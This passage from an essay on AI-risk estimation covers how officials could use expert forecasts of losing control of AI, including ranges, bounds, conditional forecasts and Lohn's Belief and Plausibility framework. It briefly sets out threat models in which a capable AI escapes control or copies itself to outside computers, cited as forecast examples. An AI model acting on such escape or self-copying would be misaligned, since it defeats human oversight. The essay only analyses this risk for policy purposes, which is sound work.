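More recent work has mostly treated the estimate as a research problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which measures were most promising for reducing the probability of a catastrophe. Experts can rank measures without agreeing on how large the risk is, but an official can't tell from a ranking whether even the best measure is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues did get probabilities from the 272 experts they questioned, but theirs was a university study and no government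 had endorsed the figures.

### What governments and the news cited instead

News coverage of the International AI Safety Report mostly repeated the report's wording. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* said that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* said only that the risk still exists. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a press release that the report gave governments a strong evidence base for "the right decisions today", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. He did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

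Non-specialists' numbers also reach the news in other ways. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes a strategist at a large investment research firm who told CNBC there was a 50/50 chance that AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. Cosmos Institute has the same worry about CNBC's viewers as Gold had about people who heard Hubinger's 10%. But nothing connects the strategist's figure to a gap in an official report.

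The coverage of the report is weak evidence against the first part of the substitution claim. When the report gave no number, these readers repeated that experts disagreed and did not add one. However, a few articles and a minister's statement can't show what officials assumed in private.

### Other ways to answer

An expert who doesn't want to give a single number has several alternatives to saying nothing. The examples in this table are invented.

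| Answer | Example | What an official learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | "Between 0.1% and 10%" | Whether the whole range is on one side of the threshold for acting | Readers may assume the midpoint is the best guess |
| Bound | "At most 1% by the end of 2027" | Which precautions the risk is too small to justify | Readers may quote the limit as the estimate |
| Probability with a confidence rating | "4%, with low confidence" | A usable figure, and a warning that it could soon change | Readers may take low confidence to mean low probability |
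| Full spread of expert answers | "Half of us say under 3%, a tenth say over 30%" | How much experts disagree, and whether a minority is very worried | The result depends on who was asked, and careless answers count as much as careful ones |
| Conditional forecast | "8% without safety tests, 3% with them" | How much a policy would help | Readers may drop the condition |
| Forecast of a nearer event | "A 30% chance that an AI will copy itself to outside computers in a test by 2028" | Something to watch for, and later a way to check the forecaster | The event may reveal little about catastrophe |

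People can agree on a wide range and still disagree about its middle. The ordinary midpoint of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, but 1% is also halfway in the sense that it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one. The 2% threshold used earlier lies between these two midpoints. An expert who gives a range this wide should also say which part of it she finds most likely, so that the official doesn't have to guess.

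Upper bounds are useful when a disaster requires several things to happen together. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The chance of all three can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. So an expert who is sure there is at most a 1% chance that AI will have the abilities by the end of 2027 can say that the risk by then is at most 1%, even if she has no opinion on the other two conditions.

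Multiplying guesses for the three conditions is riskier. Someone who puts each at 50% might calculate

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

This is correct only if the second figure is estimated assuming the first condition holds, and the third assuming the first two hold. A capable AI that wanted to escape control might well find its own opportunity. In that case the third figure should be close to 100%, and the risk is about 25%.

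Conditional forecasts can fail quickly when their conditions don't hold. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the length of software tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, AI would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027, with an 80% success rate. That spring, METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, because growth had become faster than the condition assumed, but a planner who remembered only "several hours by 2027" would have been unprepared.

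The usefulness of a nearer event depends on how strongly it is connected to the catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not yet reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. She thinks that an AI would manage all the steps in a test by 2028 with 90% probability if a catastrophe is coming, and with 30% probability if it isn't. If an AI does manage them, her estimate should rise to

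(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%.

If none does, it should fall to about 0.7%, which is below the 2% threshold. An official who learned this in advance would know the test result could change the decision. If the expert had instead put the two probabilities at 90% and 85%, the result would hardly affect her estimate, even if it got a lot of news coverage.

### Belief and Plausibility

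In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a larger change. He argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. His example is a six-sided die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the other three.

He divides the total into three parts that add up to 1. C is the part that supports the outcome, N is the part that counts against it, and I is ignorance. For a star, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. He then defines

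Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

probability = C / (C + N).

Belief in a star is 1/6, because you have seen a star on only one of the six sides. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could also have stars. The probability is 1/3, the share of stars on the sides you have seen. If there is no ignorance, all three figures are the same.

The probability requires an assumption that the other two don't. It equals C + kI, where k is the share of your ignorance that you count towards the star. Lohn's formula uses k = 1/3, which assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. Someone who thought each unseen side was equally likely to be a star or a blank would use k = 1/2 and get 5/12, or about 42%.

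Lohn applies the method to a 2024 study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that both groups could, in principle, have the same Belief.

| Group | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

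If these were their real views, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against one, which would tell researchers what to investigate. Nobody asked either group for its Belief or Plausibility, though, and Lohn doubts that their Beliefs were equal. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species drove a less intelligent one extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

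The table also shows how much the probabilities depend on k. If both groups counted half of their ignorance towards catastrophe, the sceptics' probability would be about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, so the disagreement would shrink from 250-fold to twofold without any change in the evidence.

Combining experts is harder still. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If the rest is ignorance for both of them, their combined Belief is

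1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%,

and Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard method called Dempster's rule keeps only the cases where the experts agree:

(0.15 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8) ≈ 4%.

The combined figure is lower than either expert's own because the rule assumes their evidence is independent and counts both 15% and 20% as evidence against catastrophe, since they are below 50%. But few people would start from 50% for human extinction. If both experts had started from 1%, and independent evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, the ordinary rules of probability would give a combined figure of about 81%.

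Most AI experts read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works rather like an average and would give the two experts a combined estimate of about 17%. He admits that the choice of method can produce strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. He values them mainly as a way to make experts explain their uncertainty.

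An official may still not know what to do with the answer. One of Lohn's examples has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Without the precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, the expected loss could then be anything from 0.05 to about 49.9. Acting on Belief would lead the official to reject this precaution and nearly every other one against a danger too new to have left much evidence, while acting on Plausibility would lead her to buy it and nearly any other against a danger that nobody can rule out.

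She could compromise by choosing k herself. The precaution is worth buying when

0.001 + 0.996k > 0.02,

or when k is above about 1.9%. But when ignorance is nearly total, k is almost the same thing as the probability of catastrophe, so she has to make the judgment that the expert wanted to avoid. The method works better when the interval is narrower. With a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 25%, she can buy the precaution without choosing k at all.

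Lohn wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He expects that admitting ignorance will sometimes produce alarmingly high Plausibility and lead to more aggressive policies.

AI companies have already made some decisions in roughly this way. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company's tests had not definitively shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but they could not rule it out either. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. Acting on plausibility made sense there because filtering some requests does a company little harm compared with the harm a biological attack would do. It is much harder to defend for a ban on a whole technology,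 because a mistaken ban would also do great harm.
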